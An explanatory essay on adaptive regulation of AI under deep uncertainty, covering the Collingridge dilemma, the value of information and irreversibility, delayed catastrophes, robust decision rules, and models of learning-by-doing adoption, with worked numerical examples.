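# Adaptive regulation of AI when the risks cannot be quantified

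## What adaptive regulation is, and why AI risk invites it

Under adaptive regulation, a regulator revises a rule as evidence about a risk arrives, instead of judging the risk once and leaving the rule alone. American and European regulators already handle air pollution, aircraft safety and medicines partly in this way. A number of lawyers and economists want governments to do the same for artificial intelligence (AI), because nobody can yet say how dangerous advanced AI systems will be. Informed people disagree enormously about the danger, and the systems change faster than legislatures can pass laws.

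### The one-time judgment

Regulators ordinarily decide whether to adopt a rule by estimating the harm it would prevent and multiplying that by the probability that the harm would otherwise occur. They compare the result with the expense of compliance, the useful products that would never reach anyone, and any new harm the rule would cause. If the expected benefit is larger, they adopt the rule and move on to other matters. This works fairly well for a rule about guards on factory presses, since inspectors have decades of injury records and presses do not change much.

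Even a rule based on sound judgment can become outdated. McCray, Oye and Petersen's *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010), which surveyed American environmental, health and safety programs, points out that science, technology and compliance costs all change after a rule takes effect, so its real costs and benefits drift away from the balance regulators intended. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), gives a small example. Regulators once required makers of cast metal parts to add extra metal, to allow for what engineers did not know about casting. Engineers later came to understand casting well, but the requirement stayed. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) gives a political reason why such rules persist: agreement on a rule is hard to win, so institutions tend to protect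 the rule they have.

With advanced AI, the regulator cannot complete even the first judgment. Suppose it must decide whether to permit the release of a model more capable than any on the market, and that release would be worth $100 billion to society while the feared catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. (Both figures are invented, and the second surely leaves out most of what matters.) Release then passes the test if the probability of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000. If one expert puts that probability at 1 in 10, the expected harm is $10 trillion, a hundred times the benefit, and permitting release would be reckless. If another puts it at 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $1 billion, a hundredth of the benefit, and forbidding release would be wasteful. More careful work on the benefits does not help, because even doubling them only moves the threshold to 1 in 500, which is still far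 below the first expert's estimate and far above the second's.

The regulator also cannot safely average the two estimates. The ordinary average is about 1 in 20, far over the threshold. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for combining estimates this far apart, is 1 in 1,000, exactly the threshold. The choice of averaging method would therefore determine the regulator's decision, and no evidence about AI bears on that choice.

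AI experts differ by orders of magnitude on the probability of catastrophe, and they also disagree about what kind of outcome to expect. Skladany notes in *Adaptive AI Laws* that some people expect AI to bring explosive economic growth, others expect it to impoverish all but a few, and others expect nothing very remarkable.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Under risk, the decision-maker does not know what will happen but knows the odds, as a casino does. Under uncertainty, which economists now call Knightian, there are no odds to know, because past cases are too few or too unlike the present one to yield them. Much of the psychology of judgment rests on problems with known odds. Pilditch (2024) explains in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* that experimenters had people draw balls from urns or cards from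 decks because such tasks have a precise right answer, and critics have long objected that real problems often lack that structure.

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would yield them. AI risk is unquantifiable in this sense. Many people put a number on it, some after careful thought, but there is no number, or method of reaching one, that the others would have to accept.

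One serious objection is that rational belief always takes the form of probabilities. On this view, a regulator who permits the release above is acting as though the chance of catastrophe were under 1 in 1,000, even if no one writes the figure down. That seems right, and it means deep uncertainty doesn't excuse the regulator from choosing. But the regulator still needs a way to decide which figure to act on and to defend it to people who hold a different one.

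AI risk is hard to quantify partly because of AI itself. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) treats AI as a complex system, one whose many parts interact in ways that make the whole hard to predict from the parts. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error in training will fall as they add data and computing power, but they are much worse at predicting which abilities will appear. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, to resist AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25% of them, where earlier models had solved 2%. Failures are also hard to forecast because many products run on the same underlying model. A defect in that model can affect all of them at once, so a record of small, separate accidents may be a poor guide to the size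 of a large joint one.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is a problem to wait until more is known about a technology before regulating it. Early on, society can control the technology easily because few people depend on it and few firms have invested in it, but nobody yet knows which effects need controlling. Later the effects are clear, but the technology is so built into the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

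Lawmakers risk regulating AI too early or too late. Skladany warns that a law that comes too early may discourage discovery, while one that comes too late may find the harm well under way and a new set of billionaires ready to influence whatever regulation follows. Kolt and colleagues use the example of a pandemic. Border closures work best before anyone has full information about the disease. By the time the information is complete, the disease may have spread too far for closures to matter, so the case for a strong measure can weaken even as the evidence about the threat improves. How closely AI resembles a pandemic is debatable. The comparison fits best where a failure would spread quickly between connected systems, and Kolt and colleagues treat the degree of connection as a central consideration.

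One way round the dilemma would be to legislate early in language broad enough to cover later developments. *Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026) calls this the "future-proof" ideal and argues against it using the history of the European Union's AI Act. The draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by purpose, with strict duties for uses such as medicine and light ones for harmless uses. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on a general-purpose model that can help with a diagnosis, write a poem or produce software. The draft had no way to assign such a model to one purpose, so the European Parliament had to add a new chapter that regulates general-purpose models by their capability, measured by computing power, whatever their use. It could do so easily only because the Act was still a draft. Schrepel thinks the old scheme would have become entrenched if the Act had already been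 in force. That is a conjecture, since legislators can amend an Act at any time, but they would have had to repeat the whole legislative procedure while the models spread.

Collingridge's own advice was to prefer decisions that people can later correct. Adaptive regulation applies that advice to the rule itself.

### The loop, and what makes it planned

The process repeats three steps. In monitoring, someone collects evidence on the hazard and on how the rule is working. For the model release above, that might be test results and incident reports from the developer. In review, a body required to do so checks whether the assumptions behind the rule still hold. In revision, someone with the legal power to change the rule tightens or loosens it, and monitoring starts again under the new rule.

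Each part can fail separately. McCray and colleagues found American programs that changed rules without gathering fresh evidence on the rules' effects, which they call changing without learning. They found the reverse at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which produced a series of studies on the effects of its past safety rules. None of the staff they interviewed there knew of a case in which the agency had used the studies to adjust a rule.

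American air-quality law comes closest to a complete loop of research, review and revision. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards for the main pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarize the research on a pollutant, and an outside committee checks the summary before policy officials consider whether to recommend a new standard. For particulate matter, the reviews helped change what the agency regulated. It began with visible smoke, then moved to particles under 10 micrometers across and later to those under 2.5, as studies linked the worst health effects to smaller particles. Congress also funded a ten-year research program on particulate matter to inform future reviews. The reviews often ran late, and several began only after a court ordered them.

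Legislatures often amend laws, usually after something has gone wrong. Adaptive regulation is planned when the rule specifies who will revise it, when, and on what evidence. McCray and colleagues set two conditions for using the term: a prior commitment to reconsider the policy from scratch, and a systematic effort to produce new evidence for that review. They collected 32 American initiatives that supposedly involved regular revision, and five met the conditions. They gathered the cases informally, by asking administrative lawyers and agency staff among others, so five in 32 isn't a measured rate, but it does suggest that an intention to revise a rule is a poor guide to whether planned revision will follow. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, observe that every American president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing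 rules, and that progress has been slow.

The main tools are these:

- A scheduled review obliges a regulator to reconsider a rule at set intervals, as the Clean Air Act does.
- A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it.
- Staged approval gives permission in steps, each wider than the last and each dependent on evidence from the one before, as the European Medicines Agency has tried with some new drugs.
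- A trigger is a preset condition, such as a test result, that brings a stated restriction or duty into force.
- A regulatory sandbox lets firms try out a product under a regulator's supervision, and *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) counts sandboxes among the AI Act's instruments for regulatory learning.

These tools are all bets on the value of information, which is how much better a decision turns out, on average, if the decision-maker sees some evidence first.

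Revising rules has drawbacks. Firms plan around rules, and they suspect that changeable ones will only get stricter, according to IRGC's summary of a talk by the political scientist Kenneth Oye. Regulators fear that changing a rule will discredit the reasons they gave for it. Schrepel worries about the rule of law, since an authority that can change its rules at will can enforce them arbitrarily. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024), which argues for the approach, also lists insufficient oversight among its risks. Planning reviews in advance partly addresses the concerns about changing rules. If firms know when a review will happen and what evidence will count, they can prepare for a new rule even though they cannot foresee what it will be.

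### Where the disagreement lies

People who accept that AI risk is deeply uncertain hold four broad views on how far to rely on learning. Some would let companies deploy AI and correct the harms as they appear, arguing that much of the evidence comes only from use. Others would slow adoption and learn in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, support this view with an economic model in which society learns about a technology's risks over time and does best to adopt it gradually. A third group, including Skladany and Schrepel, would legislate now and provide for revisions in the rule itself. A fourth group would not rely on learning at all for the worst outcomes, because they argue the lesson may come too late. Kolt and colleagues partly agree. They want governance that adapts, but they also want regulators to act before the evidence is complete,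 for instance by tightening a safety standard on the interim results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behavior from a model.

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, because information about them is scarce at first and they keep changing. For extreme outcomes, it adds separate strategies, such as planning in advance around imagined scenarios. The air-quality case suggests why extreme outcomes need separate treatment. Particulate pollution does its damage gradually, in many cities and over many years, so the agency could study the harm that occurred under one standard and write a better one. That harm was terrible for the people who suffered it, but society survived to learn from it. The four views differ on whether AI will also allow regulators to learn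 from early harm, or whether the first clear evidence of the danger may be the catastrophe itself.

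## What evidence is worth before an irreversible step

A small example with invented numbers shows how much evidence can be worth. A regulator must decide whether to permit an AI system and puts the chance that it is dangerous at 0.2. Permitting the system brings a benefit of 3 units if it is safe and an irreversible loss of 10 units if it is dangerous. Refusing brings neither benefit nor loss.

Permitting the system today is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.4 on average. That is better than refusing, so a regulator with only those two options should permit it. Now suppose the regulator can also wait a year for a test. People go without a useful system during that year, so the example multiplies every payoff by 0.9. With a perfect test, the regulator permits the system only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 3 = 2.16, more than five times the value of permitting now.

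Real tests miss some dangerous systems. Suppose a test catches half of them and never fails a safe one. The probability that a system is dangerous and still passes is then 0.1, and waiting is worth 0.9 × (2.4 − 0.1 × 10) = 1.26. If the test catches a share *d* of dangerous systems, waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.4 + 2*d*), which exceeds 0.4 once *d* passes about 0.02. So a test that misses nearly 98% of dangerous systems would still justify the year's delay, because at a 0.2 chance of danger the permit barely breaks even and the regulator gives up very little by waiting. The test that catches half of dangerous systems could also wrongly fail almost 40% of safe ones, and waiting would still be the better choice.

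The value of information, the average gain from seeing the evidence first, is 2.16 − 0.4 = 1.76 for the perfect test and 0.86 for the half-reliable test. Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open because later evidence could change it. It is calculated by comparing a year's wait that brings evidence with a year's wait that brings none. A regulator that waits and learns nothing will permit the system anyway and get 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the quasi-option value of the perfect test is 2.16 − 0.36 = 1.80. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the value of information is distinct from quasi-option value but bounds it. In this example it is a lower bound, and the difference of 0.04 is the value lost by delaying permission for a year.

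All of this depends on the loss being permanent. If the regulator could spot a dangerous system in use and withdraw it early enough to limit the loss to 1, permitting now would be worth 2.4 − 0.2 = 2.2, slightly more than waiting for a perfect test.

The result also depends on the assumed 0.2 chance of danger. If the chance is 0.05 instead, permitting now is worth 2.35 and waiting for the half-reliable test is worth 2.34, so the regulator should permit now. With this test and these payoffs, the regulator should permit at once if the chance of danger is below about 0.05, wait and follow the test if it is between 0.05 and 0.375, and refuse outright if it is higher, because even a system that passes would be too risky. A regulator can therefore use this method to value evidence only after someone has supplied a probability.

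### The irreversibility effect and its exceptions

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave this reasoning its classic form in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered land development that could not be undone, and concluded that efficient policy would generally restrict it to some degree. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), Narain, Hanemann and Fisher write that the two papers established that a decision-maker has reason to hold back from an irreversible step, even at some cost, when future benefits are uncertain and learning is possible. They call this the irreversibility effect.

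The effect makes waiting more attractive, but not always better than permitting now. At a 5% chance of danger, waiting without a test is worth 0.235 less than permitting now. The half-reliable test closes nearly all of that gap, but permitting is still slightly better.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to grant a permit, or for projects whose benefits rise in proportion to their scale. But much of AI policy concerns degree, such as how many people may use a system or how much it may do without supervision, and the result may not hold there. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of better information can favor either more or less activity today, depending on how the future value of a little more activity now varies with what people later believe.

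Narain and colleagues discuss one of Epstein's cases, in which a firm must buy machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, the firm buys fewer machines when it expects to learn the price later. If they can't, it buys more, because with too few machines it couldn't increase output much if the price turned out to be high. Narain and colleagues don't count this second result as a true exception to the irreversibility effect, because they define the effect as a move towards whichever choice leaves the most freedom later, which needn't be the smallest investment.

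*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) presents a more troubling case for regulators. In its model, people consume a good over two periods. The good may turn out to be toxic, and the damage in the second period depends on how much of it has accumulated, as with asbestos or carbon dioxide. The paper compares two societies that face the same risk at the start, but one expects its scientists to learn more before the second period. It examines whether that society should consume less today.

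A society that expects to learn more about a danger has a reason to consume more now. Better knowledge will let it match later consumption to the true danger, so it can expect to be better off in the future and has less need to make sacrifices today. It also has a reason to consume less, because news that might be very good or very bad makes the future more variable, and cautious people save against that. Gollier and colleagues find that the second reason outweighs the first only if the society's "prudence" is more than twice its risk aversion.

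Risk aversion and prudence both describe the curvature of the utility function *v*, which translates consumption into well-being. Risk aversion, −*v*″/*v*′, measures dislike of a gamble. Prudence, −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how much more people save when the future becomes riskier. In the standard case of constant relative risk aversion γ, at consumption *c*, risk aversion is γ/*c* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*c*. Prudence is then more than double risk aversion when γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. When γ = 1, expecting to learn more has no effect on consumption today.

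Nobody knows whether γ is below 1. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates from 0.1 to 100, and note that economists need a value around 30 to explain the returns on shares. If γ is above 1, the prospect of learning is a reason to consume more now.

They then add irreversibility, meaning that people cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. This constraint pushes towards caution. In a simulation with γ at 0.5, raising expected information from zero to the highest level tested cut present consumption from 10 to 4, and to below 2 when the stock was irreversible. With γ at 2, the two influences opposed each other, and the net effect changed direction as the information improved.

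Narain and colleagues answer that the condition on prudence is sufficient for the irreversibility effect but not necessary, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. Their later article, *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, again concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized. Even so, the work of Gollier and colleagues implies that a regulator deciding how widely to allow a technology whose risks accumulate can't justify a tight limit just by making the common argument that more research is on the way. It also has to explain what it could do with the results that it couldn't do if the technology had already spread.

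Caution can itself involve spending that cannot be recovered. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) weighs two opposing considerations. Society may want to pollute less now in case the damage turns out to be permanent, or to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment turns out to be useless. For AI, the equivalent equipment might be a testing laboratory or a licensing office. If waiting for the half-reliable test in the permit example requires a laboratory that has no other use, waiting is worthwhile only if the laboratory costs less than 0.86. A regulator that counts only the irreversible harms of AI, and assumes it can reverse its own restrictions without loss, will overstate the case for delay.

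These models also assume learning by waiting, where evidence arrives with time and research even if the technology isn't used more widely. If evidence comes only from use, a year's delay may bring very little of it. The economist Joshua Gans explores this possibility in a model of AI adoption.

### Catastrophes that arrive late

In the permit example, the regulator would see the loss as soon as it occurred. Liski and Salanié (2026) ask in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* what a planner should do if the loss comes long after its cause. Their opening example is the Greenland ice sheet. Past warming may already have made its catastrophic melting certain, and nobody would know for a long time.

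In Liski and Salanié's model, a planner controls a stock, such as the temperature or the number of infected people. A catastrophe becomes inevitable once the stock passes some unknown level, but it strikes only after a random delay. The planner gets no warning before it strikes, so a quiet period might mean that the stock never passed that level, or that it did and the delay has not ended. In the model, the "legacy of the past" is the probability that a catastrophe is already on its way, given that none has struck so far.

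The risk left by a past expansion of a technology can fade slowly. Suppose an expansion had a 20% chance of setting off a catastrophe, and that such catastrophes take five years on average to arrive, with the same chance of arriving in each remaining year. After one quiet year, the probability that a catastrophe is on its way is still about 17%. It falls to 8% after five quiet years and 3% after ten. If the harm were immediate, one quiet day would reduce the probability to zero. With delays like these, a regulator that widened access to an AI system every year because the previous year had gone well would have little evidence that the latest expansion was safe.

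One might expect a larger legacy always to call for more caution, but Liski and Salanié find that it depends on whether retreat would limit the damage. They compare the planner to a skater on thin ice. The first crack makes the break inevitable, but the skater can still turn back towards the shore, and how badly things end depends on how far away the shore is when the ice gives way. In a case where the planner raises the stock and then stops, it should stop where the gain from going slightly further equals the following cost, apart from a factor for the delay:

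(1 − π) × *h* × *D* + π × *D*′

Here π is the legacy. If no catastrophe is on its way, each further unit of stock has probability *h* of starting one, which would do damage *D*. If one is already on its way, each further unit can only make it worse, by *D*′.

When *D*′ is small, retreat would hardly reduce the damage, and a larger legacy makes the planner bolder. The catastrophe is probably coming and little can soften it, so the planner may as well enjoy the benefits until then. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism and show that it can be rational. When damage rises steeply with the stock, a larger legacy makes the planner retreat more sharply, then return gradually if nothing happens. In Liski and Salanié's pandemic simulation, a planner who gives great weight to lives imposes a complete lockdown at first and later lets infections climb back to where they started. A larger legacy makes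 the lockdown longer but doesn't change the level at which infections finally settle.

Liski and Salanié write about climate and disease, so their work applies only loosely to AI. Still, a company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it and perhaps limit the harm, as the skater can by turning back. Restricting the model achieves much less once the company has published the model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy.

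### Choosing without an agreed probability

Each calculation above began with somebody's probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, regulators need some other way to choose.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed the approach now known as robust decision making. It aims to find a policy that performs tolerably across many models of the future instead of the policy that performs best in the most likely one. Analysts run a candidate policy through many simulated futures, each with different assumptions. They look for the combinations of assumptions under which the policy does badly, change the policy to cope with those, and run it again. Decision-makers then compare the remaining policies and the weaknesses each still has.

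The permit example is simple enough to work out by hand. The table shows each policy's average payoff for four estimates of the danger.

| Chance of danger | Permit now | Wait for the half-reliable test | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.87 | 2.63 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 2.35 | 2.34 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 1.26 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −2.20 | −0.18 | 0 |

Waiting is the best of the three policies in only one row, but for any chance of danger from 0 to 0.4, it is never more than 0.3 worse than the best one. In that range, permitting now can be 2.2 worse, and refusing can be 3 worse. People who cannot agree on the probability could therefore still agree to wait.

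The agreement lasts only as long as they accept the range. If someone believes the chance of danger is 0.5, waiting falls 0.9 behind refusing, and the gap grows from there. Deciding which futures are plausible enough to include is a rough judgment of probability, so the method reduces the disagreement without removing it. The method also depends on the quality of its models. Water planners, who have used robust decision making, can draw on river records and tested models of how rivers behave. Nobody has a tested model of how an AI system would cause a catastrophe, and a policy can look robust only because the analysts never imagined the future in which it fails.

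Maximin needs even less information. The regulator chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the permit example, permitting now can lead to a loss of 10. Waiting for the half-reliable test can lead to a loss of 9 if a dangerous system passes. Refusing can't lead to any loss, so the regulator refuses.

The standard objection to maximin is that it would have a regulator refuse an irreversible step even if the chance of danger were one in a billion. John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that a person who followed maximin would turn down an excellent job in another city because the plane there might crash. Refusing may also have a terrible worst case. If an AI system might cause a pandemic but might also help to stop one, the worst case of either choice is mass death, and maximin gives the regulator little guidance. The regulator could sensibly ask which outcome is more likely, but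 that would bring probabilities back into the decision.

In *Maximin* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein says that maximin is in general a bad rule for regulators but may be attractive in four situations. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis could already support it in the first two, where the worst case is either very bad and not improbable, or improbable but so bad that its expected harm is still large. In the third, the probabilities have "fat tails", so extreme outcomes are more likely than moderate ones would suggest. The fourth is Knightian uncertainty. AI plausibly falls under the last two. But Sunstein warns that the rule is also hardest to apply in these two situations if removing the danger would mean giving up enormous benefits, which AI's supporters expect it to bring. Maximin is easiest to defend when giving up an option would sacrifice little and the option's worst case is extinction.

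Some lawyers reach a similar conclusion through the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the principle obliges states under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They accept that scientists disagree about the probability, and base their argument on the size of the harm and wide agreement that the risk is not zero. That is a reasonable argument for doing something, but it doesn't establish how much a state should do, because a great many activities carry some risk. The version of the principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which Gollier and colleagues quote, covers only "cost-effective measures". To identify those, a state still has to judge how likely the harm is.

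### Learning when some errors are final

Computer scientists have studied a stricter version of the problem, in which a machine starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and has to learn how to act. Most algorithms with a mathematical guarantee of success work by trying everything, assuming that good results later can make up for early mistakes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, drop that assumption because a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

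A choice called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes the two in advance. A machine that tries one may be stuck with low reward, but if it avoids both, it may miss the high reward. No algorithm can guarantee a good result, because the machine can only learn which action is which by taking one, and that step is irreversible.

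Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the machine a mentor. At each step, the machine acts on its own if its situation is similar enough to one in which it has already asked for help. Otherwise it asks the mentor what to do and does that. It needs no estimate of how dangerous its surroundings are. Plaut and colleagues prove that as the run gets longer, the average gap between the machine's reward and the mentor's approaches zero, as does the share of steps on which the machine asks for help.

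The proof assumes that what the mentor does in one situation remains a good guide in similar situations. It also assumes that the machine can measure similarity perfectly, though Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem. The machine must also observe its situation completely and know in advance a limited set of possible strategies that includes the mentor's.

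It can also take a very long time before the machine rarely needs to ask for help. If *n* numbers describe its situation, the bound on how many questions it asks over *T* steps grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one number and more than 530,000 with ten, so with ten the machine might have to ask on over half of its steps. Plaut and colleagues describe such bounds as only barely good enough, and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

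The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so a machine whose mentor chooses Hell will choose it too. The result is therefore most useful where someone already knows which errors are fatal, as an experienced surgeon does when supervising a surgical robot. A regulator of advanced AI can consult experts, but none of them has seen the catastrophe, and they disagree about what would cause it. People also learn caution from bad experiences they survive, such as serious food poisoning, and Plaut and colleagues note that their model leaves out this kind of learning.

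## The case for using AI and correcting it as harms appear

Supporters of early deployment argue that many of AI's harms appear only once people use the systems in ordinary life. If they are right, delaying deployment postpones both the benefits and the evidence about these harms, so a regulator that waits a year faces the same decision with no more of that evidence.

### What testing misses

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives several examples of failures that testers did not find. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients seemed accurate in the company's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in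 the test data it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already diagnosed. An early version of the Bing chatbot went wrong in long conversations, apparently because its developers never expected conversations to last more than a few turns.

Better tests might have caught both faults. Some harms are harder to test for because they depend on how people and institutions adjust. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) gives the example of education. A chatbot makes students' work harder to assess and may reduce their motivation, but it may eventually give them new ways to learn. A short trial could easily detect the early problems and miss the later benefit. The journal's summary of the article, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, also lists misinformation and the replacement of workers as harms that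 are hard to assess before deployment.

Politicians often ask for evidence of harm before they regulate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom and several members of Congress from California opposed the state's AI bill SB 1047 on the grounds that it addressed future risks nobody had observed. If harm appears only when people use AI systems, requiring evidence of it means letting people use them before anyone knows whether they are safe. This is reasonable if someone gathers the resulting evidence and acts on it.

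### A two-period model

Learning by doing means getting evidence about harm that becomes available only when people use a technology or scale it up. Gans models what this implies for the pace of AI adoption. A planner chooses how widely society adopts AI in each of two periods, from *x* = 0 (nobody) to *x* = 1 (everybody). Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b* per period. If AI is harmful, each unit also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*, so nobody would knowingly adopt a harmful system. The planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability µ.

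If it is harmful, a signal of harm appears by the end of the first period with probability *x*₁, the level of adoption in that period. If it is safe, no signal ever appears. A signal therefore settles the question, while a quiet period lowers the planner's estimate from µ to

µ̃ = µ(1 − *x*₁) / [µ(1 − *x*₁) + (1 − µ)]

The numerator is the probability that AI is harmful but no harm has appeared. The denominator is the probability that no harm has appeared, whether or not AI is harmful. If µ is 0.3 and half of society adopts AI, a first period without visible harm lowers the estimate to about 0.18. The estimate stays at 0.3 if nobody adopts AI and falls to zero if everybody does.

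Suppose *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and the planner discounts the second period by a factor δ of 0.9. Without learning, full adoption is worth 1 − 4µ per period before discounting, so the planner adopts AI only if µ is below 0.25.

Now suppose that the planner can learn, and can withdraw AI if it proves harmful. Full adoption in the first period is then worth

(*b* − µ*d*) + δ(1 − µ)*b* = (1 − 4µ) + 0.9(1 − µ) = 1.9 − 4.9µ

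The second term counts only the case in which AI is safe, because the planner withdraws it otherwise. The total is positive when µ is below 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. Between 0.25 and 0.39, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to learn whether AI is safe. At µ = 0.3, it expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 later.

The 2024 draft gives this cutoff as (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* − δ*b*), which would be 0.61 with these numbers. The minus sign in the denominator is a mistake. At µ = 0.5, which is below that cutoff, full adoption is worth 1.9 − 2.45 = −0.55, so the planner would do better never to adopt.

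### When adoption cannot be undone

In the irreversible version, adoption in the second period can't fall below its level in the first. If the planner adopts *x*₁ now and goes on to full adoption after a quiet period, the expected value is

(*x*₁ + δ)(*b* − µ*d*) + δµ(*d* − *b*)*x*₁(1 − *x*₁)

The first part is what the same plan would be worth without learning, and the second is the value of learning. Learning is worth nothing at *x*₁ = 0, because nobody has used AI and no harm can have shown. It is also worth nothing at *x*₁ = 1, because the planner finds out everything but can no longer change anything. The best level, capped at 1, is

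*x*₁ = ½ + (*b* − µ*d*) / [2δµ(*d* − *b*)]

Full adoption is now best only up to a µ of about 0.15. At µ = 0.20, the best level is about 0.69. Some adoption remains worthwhile up to a µ of about 0.29, slightly beyond the point at which a planner who couldn't learn would refuse it. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period for several values of µ.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
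|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.27 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The draft has errors here too. Its formula for the best level gives 0.94 at µ = 0.20, and it recommends some adoption up to µ of about 0.33. That cutoff is too high because the draft never compares partial adoption with no adoption. At µ = 0.3, even the best partial level loses about 0.07 on average. The corrections narrow the range of beliefs that justify early adoption but do not change the direction of the argument. Gans (2025), the version published in *Economic Policy* under the same title, draws the same general conclusions in its abstract.

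Gans wrote the paper partly in answer to Acemoglu and Lensman, whose model assumes learning by waiting, which he calls "lab learning." He shows how each of the two kinds of learning affects first-period adoption, compared with what a planner who expects to learn nothing would choose. An optimist is someone who would adopt AI even without learning, which in the example means µ below 0.25.

| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
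|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Accelerate | Delay if optimistic, accelerate if pessimistic |
| Learning by waiting | No change | Delay if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The choice between the two rows can matter as much as any estimate of the danger. When adoption is irreversible and µ = 0.20, the planner should have 69% of society adopt AI at once under learning by doing. But if a laboratory could detect a harmful system with a probability above 0.37, the planner should let nobody adopt AI until the laboratory has reported. Two people who agree on the danger and the benefits could therefore give opposite advice if they disagree about where the evidence will come from.

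Learning by doing also works less well if use does not reliably reveal harms. In the model, full use always exposes a harm within one period. If it did so only half the time, the cutoff for reversible adoption would fall from 0.39 to 0.30. Social media is a discouraging precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that its harms are extremely hard to attribute and the research is still inconclusive, although a large part of humanity has used these platforms for years. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a newspaper column, Gans himself notes the worry that social media damages children's mental health, and adds that regulators have no simple remedy now that the platforms are everywhere.

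### Small trials and sandboxes

The column recommends more small-scale experiments with AI, to find harms early enough to limit the damage. The advice is sensible, but the model doesn't support it very well. With reversible adoption and µ = 0.3, the planner continues after a first period without observed harm only if at least 22% of society took part. A smaller trial has an expected loss and doesn't change the planner's decision.

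In the model, the chance of spotting a harm is proportional to the number of users. A trial in which investigators look hard for problems could have a much higher chance than its number of users would suggest. If a closely watched trial at 5% adoption had a 90% chance of exposing a harm, it would be worth 0.54, against 0.43 for full adoption. Whether the need to learn from use justifies wide use therefore depends on how much more a regulator can learn by watching a few users closely than by letting everyone use the AI and waiting for complaints.

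Regulatory sandboxes are meant to provide trials of this kind, and *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) makes a theoretical case for them. A tax matched to the harm, economists' usual remedy for a product that harms others, doesn't achieve the best outcome here because developers hold different beliefs about the risks and the regulator can't observe those beliefs. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator first decide whether an algorithm can go straight to the public or must start in a sandbox, then release or withdraw it based on the sandbox results. In their model, this achieves the best outcome for society.

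Firms may not run enough such trials on their own. Gans reports that an earlier version of that paper found that a firm generally has less incentive than society to learn about the harms of its AI. He sees a similar problem between governments, since each can use the evidence from other countries' use of AI and so has some reason to let them go first.

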